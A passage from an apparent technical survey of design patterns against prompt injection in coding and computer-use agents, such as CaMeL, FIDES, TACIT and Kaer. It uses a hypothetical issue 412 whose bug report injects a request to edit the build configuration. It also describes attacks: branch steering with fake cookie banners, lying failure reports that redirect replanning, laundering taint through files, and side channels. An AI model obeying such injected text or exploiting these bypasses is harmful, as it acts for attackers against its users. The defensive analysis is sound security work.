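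They then match the patterns to ten applications. They consider both planning patterns suitable for an assistant that handles email and calendars, because the choice and order of its actions are very unlikely to depend on the contents of a stranger's email. For a software engineering agent, they list only the Dual LLM pattern. Their discussion of a file-managing assistant suggests this is because an agent can't easily commit to a minimal set of commands when the choice of each command depends on the results of earlier ones.

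The software engineering case study compares three designs. One asks the user to confirm sensitive actions, which removes much of the benefit of automation. Another lets the agent consult only trusted documentation and code, which is secure but makes the agent much less useful. The safest replaces untrusted documentation with the strict description of functions that Willison doubted, so the agent loses all the explanations and worked examples. All three assume that the user sets the task and the agent consults outside material while doing it. But in issue 412, a stranger's text describes the task itself, and a list of functions can't convey what is wrong with the date parser.

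### A plan for issue 412

Suppose the maintainer types "fix issue 412" and the privileged model has to write the plan before anyone opens the issue. It could produce something like this:

| Step | What the plan fixes | What it leaves blank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch issue 412 | Nothing |
| 2 | Run the reproduction script in a safe environment | The script |
| 3 | Open the faulty file | Which file |
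| 4 | Correct the fault | What the fault is, and the edit |
| 5 | Run the tests | Nothing |
| 6 | Open a pull request if the tests pass, and stop otherwise | Whether they pass |

A quarantined model can use the traceback to fill in the file at step 3, but the plan fails at step 4. An ordinary agent would guess at the cause, perhaps that the parser expects four digits, and read the function to check. If the function looked correct, the agent might search for its callers and find that another module had already truncated the year. Each command depends on the output of the one before, and the first depends on the contributor's prose. The quarantined model could write the edit, but the contributor would then control the patch, as in the Dual LLM pattern.

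Step 6 has a similar problem. When a test fails, a coding agent normally reads the test output and tries again. This plan can only stop, because its author didn't know which test would fail or why.

The privileged model may read the maintainers' own code before it plans, since that code is trusted. But reading the code doesn't show which of the 2,048 files are relevant.

A request to rename the function parse_date to parse_datetime everywhere and run the tests fits the pattern much better. The plan can list the maintained files that contain the old name, replace it in each one, run the tests, and then either open a pull request or report the failure. The files determine how many times the replacement step runs, but not what it does. No model has to read them, so an injection in a comment has no model to influence during the renaming. The plan would miss a name that the program builds at runtime,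 but the tests might catch that, and the maintainer could then take over.

Fixing the commands doesn't always make them safe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that commits to using only "find" and "mv", which search for files and move them. An injection that can influence the arguments can still make the assistant search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. The renaming plan avoids this because the maintainer's request supplies both names and ordinary code chooses the files.

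### Plans with many branches

If the planner can't predict what the agent will find, it could try to plan for every possibility. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) did this for computer-use agents, which operate ordinary applications by clicking and typing. These agents usually look at the screen before every action, so they depend on feedback much as coding agents do.

In their version of CaMeL, the privileged model writes a complete program without seeing the screen. When the program runs, it calls a quarantined vision model to describe the screen. Another quarantined call compares the description with a prediction from the plan, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and the interpreter branches on the result. The vision model also supplies the coordinates for each click.

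The plans are much larger than those CaMeL needs for the office tasks in AgentDojo:

| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend only on values inside the plan | 79.4% | 9.4% |

About half the steps in a computer-use plan are fallbacks that don't execute on a given run. Plans for VS Code tasks averaged 36.2 tool calls and 31.2 branches.

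Foerster and colleagues report that the design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. The figure comes from 109 tasks that an undefended agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved. The planned agent solved 31 of them (28.4%) with a single attempt at each, and 62 (56.9%) when it had five independent attempts and needed only one success. The comparison is slightly unfair to the planned agent, because the undefended agent might not solve all 109 again. But the extra attempts only help a user who can tell which one worked. A project's tests could sometimes identify it, if they cover the bug.

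The planned agent solved 11 of the 12 VS Code tasks in this set within five attempts. This is encouraging for routine editor work, but the benchmark, OSWorld, tests the operation of desktop applications and provides little evidence about diagnosing faults in unfamiliar code.

The same design did less well in a later test. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) ran it on 400 web tasks, 100 of them on GitLab. Averaged over three models, it completed 13.17% of the tasks, compared with 55.12% for an undefended agent. The paper's own system completed 53.55% by planning one action at a time. It hides the untrusted parts of each page, and the privileged model writes a short program for the next action. That program fixes in advance what the agent may ask about the hidden text and how it may use the answer.

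This suggests that planning the whole task at once reduces utility more than hiding untrusted text does. The evidence is limited because Choudhary and colleagues were testing a rival design and hand-wrote the rules for what to hide. Their tasks also suit the method, since an agent can copy a customer's review into a product description without the privileged model reading it. A coding agent that planned this way could choose each command after seeing the maintainers' code, which would remove some of the blanks in the plan for issue 412. But it would still have to repair the parser without reading the report. Passing it short hints would help, but would give up the guarantee.

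Adding more branches can't solve the problem completely. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't handle tasks in which untrusted data specifies the sequence of actions, as bug reports often do when they list the steps to reproduce a crash. A plan for issue 412 could include a branch for "the fault is in the date parser", but the privileged model couldn't write the edit in that branch without knowing what the fault is. It could leave the edit to a fresh privileged model that receives the parser's code and a few typed values from the report. The branch would then amount to the typed handoff of Jacob and colleagues and would lose the same detail.

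### Branch steering

An attacker who can't add a branch to the plan may still be able to choose which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their demonstration, the plan includes a step that closes any cookie banner. The attacker buys an ad that looks like a cookie banner, the vision model returns the ad's coordinates, and the agent, following its plan exactly, clicks through to the attacker's site.

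Two defences used additional models to look for fake banners. The first caught 6 of 10 attacks and wrongly flagged 4 of 17 harmless tasks, while the second caught 5 attacks and wrongly flagged 3 tasks. A separate attack, which altered the pixels of an advertisement, got past both.

Adding branches to make a plan more useful also gives an attacker more actions to trigger. Suppose the planner, preparing for issue 412, includes a branch that edits the build configuration if the report describes a packaging error. The contributor can then trigger the edit without injecting an instruction, by inventing a traceback that mentions packaging. If the plan also lets the report supply the new setting, the contributor gets the change they wanted.

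The agent is still guaranteed to take no action outside the plan. How much protection this gives depends on the task. Foerster and colleagues point out that an attacker can send the agent to a malicious site with one false answer about a routine element. Stealing money is much harder, because the user's task must already include a transfer and the attacker must falsify at least two answers consistently, such as the recipient and the location of the confirm button. Stealing data requires a plan that both reads and sends something. Foerster and colleagues consider such plans uncommon outside narrow uses, but a coding agent's plan normally reads project files and then posts a pull request or a comment.

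*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tested steering attacks on a new benchmark of 101 tasks. The attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent in 94.4% of cases and against a plain Dual LLM agent with a branching plan in 89.5%, so separating the models gave almost no protection against them.

Before the agent reads anything untrusted, their defence, COBRA, limits which sites and tools each branch may use and which values it may send. Ordinary code then checks every web request and external tool call against the current branch's limits, and permissions don't carry over from one branch to the next. If the plan needs a security-critical value that the user hasn't given and no authorised source can supply, COBRA asks the user for it during planning.

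With these limits, attack success fell to zero, and the agent kept 97% of the plain Dual LLM agent's utility. That agent had already lost some utility by planning in advance, so the total loss compared with an undefended agent is larger than 3%. The benchmark also counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action violates the limits in force at that point, so attacks that steer the agent to a bad choice within the limits don't count.

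For issue 412, a limit that allowed edits only to the date parser and its tests would block the change to the build configuration, but not an edit that puts the year "70" in the wrong century. The planner could set this limit before reading the issue only if the maintainer had said in the request that the fault was in the parser.

Restricting an agent's plan also leaves its perception open to manipulation. Choudhary and colleagues showed that misleading content can make an agent carry out the planned action on the wrong target.

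### Replanning from a fixed list of failures

A system can start with a short plan and revise it when something goes wrong, instead of preparing for every problem. This is risky because the revision depends on a report from a component that has read untrusted text. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) limits that report to a fixed vocabulary.

Kaer coordinates several agents with different jobs, such as reading files, writing code and running terminal commands. A planner assigns each agent a subtask but cannot read its output. An agent that fails chooses one or more reasons from a list of 12, which includes "capability not granted", "input artifact absent" and "information not found". The system reports a thirteenth reason if an agent never responds. The planner receives only these reasons, with no explanation in the agent's own words.

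The planner can then change the unfinished part of the plan with seven operations. It can:

- run a subtask again
- rewrite its instructions
- change the capabilities it may use
- give it to another agent
- insert a new subtask
- remove one
- change which earlier outputs a subtask receives

Ordinary code checks the revised plan against the user's policy and against rules about which agents may receive each other's output. If a revision needs a capability outside the policy, the user has to authorise it.

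This channel can carry about as little information as a typed handoff that names one file. An agent can report any non-empty set of the 12 reasons, which gives 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 possible messages, or just under 12 bits per failure. A fixed budget of repairs limits how many times the planner will respond.

Mallick and colleagues tested Kaer on 14 tasks, each with an obstacle that appears only during execution. They ran each task five times without an attack and then ran 820 attacks in which the file-reading agent was malicious. The results below are for GPT-5.6 Sol. Magentic-One is an undefended system whose planner reads every reply. Before the task begins, ControlValve fixes rules about which agents may act.

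| System | Utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 91.4% | 65.0% |
| ControlValve | 54.3% | 30.2% |
| Kaer with failure reports in free text | 74.3% | 24.3% |
| Kaer | 64.3% | 7.7% |

Kaer did better on both measures than the rules fixed in advance, so limited replanning recovers some utility without giving the attacker control of the plan. The fixed vocabulary's effect on utility is harder to estimate, because free text raised utility by 10 points with this model but lowered it from 65.7% to 60.0% with GPT-5.6 Terra, and each figure comes from only 70 runs.

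Two of the tasks resemble a coding agent's work. In one, the agents have to list a project's failing tests even though the test program crashes partway through. It belongs to a group of tasks with unreliable tools, where Kaer succeeded in 92% of runs and Magentic-One in 96%. In the other, they have to repair a broken build in which fixing each error reveals the next. It belongs to a group of tasks whose necessary steps become clear only during the work, where Kaer succeeded in 44% of runs and Magentic-One in 80%. Retrying or splitting a subtask solves many of the problems caused by unreliable tools, and the planner can choose either repair without knowing any details.

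According to Mallick and colleagues, the tasks Kaer failed usually depended on a fact that an agent had discovered but couldn't express using the list of reasons, such as where some data was stored. Debugging is largely a matter of finding such facts. An agent working on issue 412 could report "information not found" after checking the parser, but it couldn't tell the planner that another module had shortened the year. A designer could add reasons specific to code, such as a missing import or a failed assertion, and attach a file number to each. That might help with the broken build, though nobody has tested it.

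Kaer also does nothing when every agent reports success. With a weaker model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, agents submitted builds that still didn't work and incomplete lists of failing tests, and nothing alerted the planner. When Mallick and colleagues had a model check each output against the instructions and pass on only reasons from the same list, successful runs with DeepSeek rose from 29 to 38 out of 70.

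The same check helped against attacks. In most successful attacks on Kaer, the malicious agent reported success and the next agent followed an injection in its output, with no replanning involved. Against an attacker that always used this method, the check raised the share of attacks blocked from 86.6% to 96.8% on GPT-5.6 Sol. But the check relies on a model's judgement, so it doesn't have the kind of guarantee that protects the planner.

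An attacker can also choose among the permitted repairs by lying about the cause of a failure. In 23% of attempts, a malicious agent that falsely claimed to lack a capability got its subtask reassigned to the agent the attacker wanted. Mallick and colleagues describe a more gradual version in which the agent keeps reporting missing inputs so that the planner sends it more of the other agents' output. The repair budget and the rules about which agents may receive which output limit this attack but don't prevent it.

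### A maintainer who restates the issue

The maintainer could instead read issue 412 and write out the task: "The date parser crashes on two-digit years. Make 70 mean 1970, add a test for it, and change nothing outside the parser and its tests." Every word of the task now comes from a trusted person. The agent can therefore use its ordinary loop of reading, editing and testing, without a plan fixed in advance, provided that the files and outputs it reads are trusted too.

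Restating an issue is safer than endorsing it, because the agent receives only what the maintainer understood and chose to repeat. This protection disappears if the maintainer pastes in part of the report, as a busy maintainer would want to do with a long traceback. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that most of their patterns don't stop injections in the user's own prompt, including text copied from an attacker's page.

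The drawback is that the maintainer has to read the report, probably reproduce the crash, and decide what the correct behaviour is before writing those two sentences. If that takes ten minutes per report, a project that receives 30 reports a week would need five hours. None of these studies measured the time, or how many repairs an agent completes from restated issues. For issue 412, the remaining edit may be only a few lines, so the agent saves little work. Restatement saves more work when the problem is quick to describe and the change is long, such as adding the same option to 40 commands.

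A quarantined model could draft the restatement for the maintainer to approve. This would save time, but a tired maintainer might approve "make 70 mean 2070" because it looks like a reasonable bug fix.

Asking the user only for critical values, as COBRA does, would take less effort still. However, COBRA asks while it writes the plan, before the agent has read the issue. For issue 412, its planner could sensibly ask which files the fix may change, but it would have no reason to ask about centuries.

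## Capability-based interpreters such as CaMeL

A plan written in advance fixes which actions an agent takes, but untrusted text can still fill in the arguments, such as the name of the file to edit. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) proposes a defense, CaMeL, that records where every value in the plan came from and checks that record each time the plan uses a tool.

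### How CaMeL runs a plan

CaMeL builds on the Dual LLM pattern. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions that this form excludes recursion and functions defined by the program. To get information from untrusted text, the program calls the quarantined model as a function and specifies the format of the answer, such as an email address. An interpreter, ordinary software that executes the program one statement at a time, stores the answer in a variable that the privileged model never reads.

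The interpreter also attaches capabilities to each value. In CaMeL, a capability is metadata, unlike the unforgeable right that OpenSSH's monitor passes to its child process. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the two kinds. "Sources" records where the value came from, and "Readers" records who may see it. A calendar event's readers depend on who the user and the invitees are, and its description is trusted only if the user wrote it. When the program computes one value from several others, the join rule gives the result the union of their sources and the intersection of their readers.

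Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a Python function written for that tool. The policy receives the arguments with their capabilities and either allows the call or denies it with a reason. For example, CaMeL's policy for changing a user's password allows the call only if the new password comes from a trusted source. Otherwise, it denies the call and returns the reason that the user didn't supply the password.

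No model takes part in this decision, so the interpreter can serve as a reference monitor. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models the design in a small formal language, in which the quarantined call runs in a copy of the conversation with the history erased and returns only structured data. Its noninterference theorem limits how a change in one input can affect the outputs. In the paper's worked example, an injected prompt can't change the subject or body of a message.

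### A program for issue 412

Suppose the maintainer types "fix issue 412" and the privileged model writes the following program. The GitHub and file tools are invented for this example, while `query_ai_assistant` is CaMeL's name for a call to the quarantined model.

```python
issue = get_issue(412)
path  = query_ai_assistant(f"Which file is at fault? {issue}", str)
code  = read_file(path)
patch = query_ai_assistant(f"Correct this file. {issue} {code}", str)
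write_file(path, patch)
```

Suppose also that the policy for `write_file` requires a trusted path but accepts contents from any source. The repository is public, so anyone may read every value.

| Line | Value | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `issue` | Contributor | Anyone |
| 2 | `path` | Contributor, quarantined model | Anyone |
| 3 | `code` | Maintainers, contributor, quarantined model | Anyone |
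| 4 | `patch` | Maintainers, contributor, quarantined model | Anyone |
| 5 | None: the policy denies the call | | |

Line 3 reads a file that the maintainers wrote, but the contributor influenced which file the program opened and so remains among the sources of the text. On line 5, the policy blocks the write because the contributor is among the sources of `path`, so the injected sentence can't redirect the edit to the build configuration. But the policy would also block the write if the traceback were genuine and `path` named the date parser, and the maintainer would get no repair.

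If the maintainer instead types "fix issue 412 in src/dates.py", the privileged model can put that path into the program as a fixed string. The path comes from the maintainer, so line 5 succeeds. The contents of the patch still depend on the contributor, who can get the quarantined model to interpret "70" as 2070.

Restrictions on who may read a value would matter if the program also used private data. Suppose the program passes the quarantined model a customer's crash log that only the maintainer may read. The resulting patch, which anyone could otherwise read, is then also restricted to the maintainer. A policy on public pull requests can therefore block its publication, as a secrecy label could have done in GitLost.

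### Results on AgentDojo

In published tests, CaMeL consistently stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks, but results differ on how much work it can still do. Odersky and colleagues reprint the original results for two models. The figures below are shares of tasks completed, apparently from runs with attacks present.

| Model | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% |
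| o4-mini-high | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% |

Attackers succeeded in one of 963 runs with o4-mini-high and in none with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models used the same defence, so the gap on the travel tasks is most likely due to the programs they wrote.

Later tests have mostly found lower utility. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. No attack succeeded in 629 runs, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 attack-free tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own defence. In *AutoDojo* (2026), which covers three of AgentDojo's four suites, CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 28.1% of tasks, while an undefended agent completed 63.2%. Attack success on the original injections fell from 50.4% to 0.3%. CaMeL's utility also varied with the model, from 26.3% with GPT-4o mini to 52.6% with GPT-5.4 mini.

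Some of these losses come from unfinished programs. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined CaMeL's runs with the model MiniMax-M2.7 and found that the program usually fetched the right bills, emails or documents and then stopped without answering the user or taking the requested action. Neither the attack nor the task succeeded. The privileged model had written the whole program in advance, so it couldn't add the missing steps.

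Policies also cause some of the failures. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on the 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, and it completed 49. In 22 other cases the plan ran but didn't do what the user wanted, and in at least 17 a policy blocked a harmless task. A stronger model could write better plans, but it wouldn't necessarily help with the blocked tasks, because some of them may require untrusted data in a protected argument.

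CaMeL also uses more tokens and takes longer to run. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), CaMeL with branching plans for desktop applications used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) measured 26.6 seconds per run for CaMeL, compared with 4.3 for its own defence. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, recommend replacing the quarantined model with ordinary parsing code when the data has a regular format. This would suit Python tracebacks, which list file names and line numbers in a fixed layout. Parsing would be faster and would remove the model's mistakes, but the contributor would still be the source of the file name.

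### Branches, loops and side channels

Capabilities are attached to values, but information can also leak through the program's branches. Suppose the program runs the contributor's script and posts the fixed comment "Confirmed" if the script crashes. The comment's recorded source is trusted because the privileged model wrote it, but the contributor controls whether it appears. Denning described this as an implicit flow. Her remedy would add the sources of the branch's condition to everything the branch does. In a repair program that branches on test results, the contributor would soon be listed as a source of almost every action.

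CaMeL has a strict mode, which Tallam and Miller recommend turning on automatically for any loop whose length depends on secret data. While it is on, calls that change anything would fail or require the user's confirmation.

They describe three side channels, which are signals that reveal a value without copying it:

- If a program fetches a web page once for each item in a secret list, the page's owner can count the requests. For issue 412, a loop that fetched the contributor's example page once per affected customer would reveal the number of customers. A cap on the loop or a single combined request would hide the number.
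- If a program fails only when a secret meets some condition, an observer learns one bit from each run. Returning success and failure as ordinary data, and continuing in the same way after either, removes the visible difference.
- If a program takes longer for some secrets than for others, its running time reveals something about them. Padding every run to the longest possible time prevents this, at an obvious cost in speed.

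Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, don't report testing these remedies against an attacker, but the channels are well established in older security research. Like other covert channels, they mostly threaten secrets, so a maintainer of a public project whose agent can't reach private data could reasonably give them low priority.

### What changes when the agent edits a repository

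As of October 2026, no published study appears to have run CaMeL on SWE-bench or any comparable set of repair tasks. The closest evidence comes from *Twin Agent*, whose fully separated agent repaired no bugs. CaMeL could do somewhat better because its quarantined model can write the patch. Work on a repository requires changes of plan that CaMeL can't make, and also makes it harder for the interpreter to keep capabilities accurate.

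The interpreter treats a shell command as a single call that takes a string and returns a string. It can check the input and label the output, but it can't determine which files the command read or changed. The tool's developer would therefore have to label the output with every possible source and allow only readers who may see everything the command might have opened. In the example project, nearly every command's output would then be untrusted, because some of the 2,048 files contain text from strangers.

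Tools narrower than a shell would preserve more useful labels. A tool that searches one folder for a fixed string can report exactly which files contributed to the result, and ordinary code can look up their sources. A designer could offer tools for searching, reading and replacing text, and keep the shell only for running tests. The agent would lose the unusual commands that often help with debugging, and the tests would still have effects that the interpreter can't observe.

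**Files.** Capabilities exist only inside the interpreter. When a program writes a value to disk, the file stores the text without them, and two lines are enough to erase a source:

```python
write_file("notes.txt", issue)
clean = read_file("notes.txt")
```

If `read_file` treats every project file as trusted, `clean` contains the contributor's words with a trusted label. To prevent this, the interpreter has to keep a table of files and their capabilities, update it on every write and check it on every read. A shell command that copies `notes.txt` to another name would bypass the table. To be safe, the interpreter has to apply the labels of everything the command could have read to every file it could have changed, which is as coarse as labelling a whole process.

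A patch is usually one long string, so CaMeL gives all of it one set of capabilities, whereas it can label the sender, date and text of an email separately because they are separate values. If the quarantined model wrote the patch after reading issue 412, its label lists the contributor as a possible source of every character, even in lines copied unchanged from the maintainers' code. The label also doesn't measure how much the contributor influenced the patch. It would be the same if the privileged model had written the entire edit and taken only the choice between 1900 and 2000 from the issue.

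A policy that required trusted contents would reject all such patches, while one that accepted any contents would let the contributor influence the code. Because policies are ordinary Python, they can also inspect the arguments. A policy for issue 412 could accept a patch from any source if it changes only the date parser and its tests and adds no imports. Like COBRA's limits, this policy would still accept a patch that gets the century wrong.

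Tallam and Miller suggest making checks stricter as the potential harm of an action increases. They would permit reading public data after a basic check, ask for confirmation before changes within the user's own environment, and reserve the strictest rules for actions that are irreversible or visible outside that environment. For example, a coding agent could be allowed to apply a tainted patch to the working copy but not to release it, so that the patch can at least reach the tests and a human reviewer.

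### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL discovers a forbidden call only when the program reaches it. In the five-line program for issue 412, it would pay for two calls to the quarantined model before refusing to write the file. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the program first. It works in four steps:

1. Ordinary code converts the program into a finite set of states, one for each point the program can reach, with arrows for the possible next steps.
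2. It marks which variables could contain untrusted data. Answers from the quarantined model get the least trusted mark, and anything computed from them inherits it.
3. A model checker, a program that examines every possible path through the states, tests the plan against a set of rules. (It has nothing to do with language models.)
4. If a path breaks a rule, that path becomes feedback to the privileged model, which can rewrite the plan before any tool runs.

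The rules are formulas in temporal logic, which describes the order of events. In the formulas below, AG means "in every state on every path", and A[p U q] means "on every path, p holds until q does". The first forbids writing to an untrusted path, and the second forbids opening a pull request before the tests have run:

AG(call_write_file ⇒ path_trusted)

A[¬call_open_pull_request U call_run_tests]

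CaMeL's own policies check one call at a time, so they can't easily express rules that depend on several calls. CaMeLoT can express such rules, and it can also require something to happen eventually, for example that an agent close or escalate every incident ticket it opens.

CaMeLoT reproduced 22 of the 28 policies that CaMeL uses on AgentDojo. The other six depend on facts that are unknown before the run, such as who can currently read a shared file, so CaMeL still has to check each call. In a simulated security team's workflow, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose most of the workflow's rules because CaMeL can't express them, so the result shows that CaMeLoT can express a wider range of rules, but not that it protects better against injections.

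CaMeLoT's evaluation included no coding tasks, and two simplifications would limit the method there. CaMeLoT treats each tool as a black box, so a shell command remains as opaque as it was in CaMeL. It also ignores the conditions on branches and assumes that either branch could run. It could therefore confirm that a plan runs the tests before opening a pull request, but not that the plan opens one only if the tests pass.

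### Capabilities in the agent's programming language

Odersky and colleagues build the checks into the language the agent writes. In their system, TACIT, the agent expresses its actions in Scala 3, a general-purpose language with an experimental feature called capture checking. A capability in TACIT is an unforgeable right, held as an ordinary value in the program. For example, code can write to a file only if it has the value that represents access to that file.

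With capture checking, a value's type lists the capabilities it can use. A function of type `String -> Unit` takes a string and can use no capabilities. If its body writes to file `f`, its type becomes `String ->{f} Unit`, and the compiler rejects it wherever the program requires a function without capabilities. This check happens before the code runs, so it covers every input. Agent code must also be written in a safe subset of Scala that excludes features that could hide a capability from the compiler.

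TACIT uses these types to protect secrets. A file in a protected folder reaches the agent's code inside a wrapper called `Classified`. The code can transform the contents only with a function that has no capabilities, so that function can't print them, save them or send them over the network. The result stays in the wrapper. If the agent summarises a private crash log with a trusted local model and prints the summary, the user sees the text but the agent's own model receives only `Classified(****)`. The wrapper lasts through later turns of the conversation, whereas CaMeL's labels would be lost once a value entered the model's context as plain text.

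In a test on a small Scala project with a folder of secrets, Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials per model, 120 with injections and 11 in which the user asked for the secrets directly or by deception. With the wrapper, neither model leaked any secrets. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Only three of the 13 leaks came from injections, so the experiment is better evidence that the wrapper protects against malicious users than that it protects against malicious files.

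TACIT is also the only one of these systems with a repair result. On the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% through TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tools, a difference of five tasks. Odersky and colleagues attribute the loss to shell habits that are awkward to express in the Scala interface.

TACIT preserves so much coding ability because it lets the model that edits the code read issue 412 in full and work in the usual loop. Odersky and colleagues accept that untrusted text may influence the model, and they limit what it can then do. If the agent may write to the build configuration, the compiler will accept an edit to that file that the injected sentence requested. To prevent this, the maintainer has to exclude the file in advance. The SWE-bench tasks contained no injections, so the 41.7% doesn't measure utility under attack.

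Shell commands are a problem here too. External programs run outside Scala, so the compiler can only guarantee that the agent runs commands from a permitted list. Odersky and colleagues suggest limiting that list to safe commands, such as `git diff` and `sbt`, and adding a sandbox. But `sbt` is Scala's build tool and runs whatever code the project's build files contain. An agent that can edit those files can therefore use `sbt` to run arbitrary code, including commands that aren't on the list.

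### LACUNA and programs written in stages

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same compiler checks more flexibly. A program can contain a gap, written `agent[T](task)`, where `T` is the required result type. When execution reaches the gap, the model writes code to fill it. The compiler checks this code as if a developer had typed it there, so the code can use only the variables, tools and capabilities available at that point. The new code may contain further gaps, which lets the agent plan in stages as it learns more.

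The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one example, the model writes code that subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program expects a number. The compiler rejects all of it, so the balance stays at 100. For a coding agent, this would prevent some half-finished edits, though code with correct types can still fail partway through or do the wrong thing.

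The published tests of LACUNA cover research questions, customer service and AgentDojo's office tasks, but not software repair. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, LACUNA solved 76.0% of 392 customer-service tasks, while a baseline agent using ordinary tool calls solved 90.0%. The paper's abstract describes this as on par with the baseline, even though the gap is 14 percentage points. With the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, LACUNA solved 29.1% and the baseline 33.2%. That model had trouble writing valid Scala, and on one group of tasks the compiler rejected 89% of its code.

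On AgentDojo, LACUNA let through 7 of 949 attacks with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1 of 949 with o4-mini-high, slightly more than CaMeL. Zhao and colleagues explain that the compiler can't block an attacker who persuades the model to misuse a capability the task needs. Bug fixing gives an attacker many chances to do this, because the task always includes permission to change code.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes ELBA, a system that also writes new type-checked programs as data arrives, and adds information-flow checks while they run. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL on AgentDojo because of the extra model calls. Its policies block privileged actions based on the contents of a web page. The same rule applied to issue 412 would block the change to the build configuration, but it would also block the repair unless the maintainer made an exception.

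| System | What the checks cover | When they run | Does the model choosing actions read the issue? | Repair result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Sources and readers of each value | At each tool call | No | None published |
| CaMeLoT | Order of calls and possible taint | Before the plan runs, then at each call | No | None published |
| TACIT | Resources each piece of code can use | Before each piece of code runs | Yes | 41.7%, against 43.3% with ordinary tools |
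| LACUNA | Type of result and available resources | Before each piece of code runs | Yes | None published |

Odersky and colleagues regard the two kinds of capability as complementary and suggest adding runtime policies to TACIT's library. The file-editing method could then check whether the agent has access to the file and whose text influenced the edit. But in TACIT the model reads issue 412 before writing the edit, and the Scala code doesn't record that it did. The second check would therefore need a label on the model's whole context.

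## Tracking labels through an agent's context

An agent can keep its ordinary loop if the harness maintains one label for everything the model has read so far. The label starts as trusted, because the maintainer wrote the request. After each tool call, the harness joins the label of the result to it:

context label ← context label ⊔ result label

Ordinary code compares the context label with a policy before any consequential call. This is dynamic taint tracking, which doesn't require a plan written in advance. Its drawback is label creep, where one untrusted result entering the conversation taints every later action.

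### How quickly a coding session becomes tainted

An agent that fetches issue 412 in its first step loses its rights at that step. The maintainer can delay this loss by restating the bug in their own words. Suppose the maintainer does so, and the policy requires a trusted context for every edit and command.

| Step | Call | Label of the result | Context afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the date parser | Trusted | Trusted |
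| 2 | Search the project for code that calls it | Untrusted, because one match is in a fixture saved from a user's log | Untrusted |
| 3 | Edit the date parser | None: the policy refuses the call | Untrusted |
| 4 | Run the tests | None: the policy refuses the call | Untrusted |

The session gets stuck after two useful calls. The matching line may contain just a date, but the rule depends only on where the line came from. A search of all 2,048 files can return lines from any of the 1,048 that the maintainers didn't write, so most sessions would probably get stuck this early.

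The maintainer could waive the policy for step 3, but the taint would then persist after the session. *Tether* (2026), which describes a policy engine for monitoring agents, applies labels to files as well as to the context. Reading a file joins its label to the context's, and writing a file joins the context's label to the file's. The waived edit would therefore make the date parser untrusted. An agent that later reads it for an unrelated job would become tainted and pass the label to any file it then edits. This is label creep across a repository, and only endorsement can reverse it.

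### Labels, policies and hidden results in FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, slows the spread by controlling what the model reads.

FIDES labels each message and, where useful, each field of a tool result. For issue 412, the issue number and the maintainer's comment could be labeled trusted and the contributor's report untrusted. A tool call proposed by the model gets the label of the context that produced it, and each argument has its own label. The result gets the join of those labels and the labels of everything the tool might have read. FIDES gives the same label to everything the tool might have written, which for a shell command could be most of the project.

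Two policies use these labels. One permits a consequential call only if its label is trusted, and the other permits data to leave only if every recipient may read it. In the AgentDojo tests, transferring money always required a trusted context, but sending an email had to satisfy only one of the two. An agent that had read a stranger's email could therefore write to people who were allowed to read the information, as long as the message contained no untrusted link.

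To keep the context trusted, FIDES stores some results in opaque variables. It hides a field only if reading the field would make the context label more restrictive, whereas Willison's controller hides every result. An agent working on issue 412 would see the maintainer's comment in full and a variable name in place of the contributor's report.

The agent has two ways to look inside a variable. It can expand the variable into its context, which taints everything afterwards. Or it can put a question to a quarantined model and specify the type of answer. Constrained decoding, a method that prevents a model from generating anything outside a given format, enforces the type. The answer's label records both its source and its type, and FIDES orders types by how much information they can carry:

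boolean ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ string

A policy can then permit consequential actions after the agent has read an untrusted boolean but not an untrusted string.

Suppose a user asks an agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting it finds to the calendar. The agent asks the quarantined model whether the emails contain a request and reads the yes-or-no answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model puts the details in a second variable, and the agent passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it. An attacker can add a false meeting but can't make the agent send money.

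With the same method, the quarantined model would write a patch for issue 412 into a variable, and the agent would pass it to an editing tool. This would be a trusted call with an untrusted argument. The general policy for consequential calls also requires trusted arguments, so it would block every patch based on the report. The version that Costa and colleagues tested ignores the labels of arguments, so it would allow any patch that resulted from the contributor's text.

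### What the guarantee covers

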